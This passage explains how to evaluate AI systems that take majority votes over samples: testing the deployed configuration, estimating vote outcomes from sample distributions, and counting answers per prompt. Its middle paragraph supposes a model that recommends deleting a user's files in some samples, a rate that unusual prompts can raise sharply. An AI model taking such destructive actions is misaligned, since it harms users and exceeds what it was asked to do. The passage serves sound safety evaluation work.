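If the rule belongs to the whole system, an evaluator should test the system as users will meet it, with the same prompt, temperature, number of votes and tie-breaking rule. Anthropic's testing of Mythos 5 and Fable 5 in June 2026 is a partial precedent. The two have the same weights, but Fable 5 had extra safeguards that could pass a request to an older model, Claude Opus 4.8. Anthropic chose which one to evaluate based on the purpose of each test. On cybersecurity tasks, where the safeguards were often triggered, Fable 5 performed about as well as Opus 4.8 while Mythos 5 scored far higher, so results for one configuration would have been badly wrong for the other.

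The filter view calls for a different test, one that measures how often the model gives each answer on its own, since a vote can hide a rare but dangerous tendency. Suppose a model recommends deleting a user's files in 2% of samples on a routine cleanup task. A program that takes one sample per task would delete files about 20,000 times in a million tasks, while a program that takes 11 votes would probably never do so. But if an unusual prompt raises the share to 60%, the 11-vote program deletes the files 75% of the time, and a 101-vote program does so 98% of the time. Testing the voting system on ordinary prompts would not reveal this risk.

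A good evaluation therefore needs both measurements, and an evaluator can often get the second from the first. With 1,000 samples from one prompt, an evaluator can estimate the answer distribution and calculate how votes of different sizes would turn out, without running each vote many times. This works poorly near an even split. If the model gives one of two answers 51% of the time, it takes about 6,800 samples for that answer to have a 95% chance of leading.

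Evaluators should also count the answers to each exact prompt separately. Gemma 4, for example, would have seemed to randomize in matching pennies if its choices had been pooled across prompts. And if developers have trained a model on its own majority answers, its samples may all agree even when the answer is wrong. Evaluators can then tell whether the agreed answers are accurate only by testing the model on questions with known answers.
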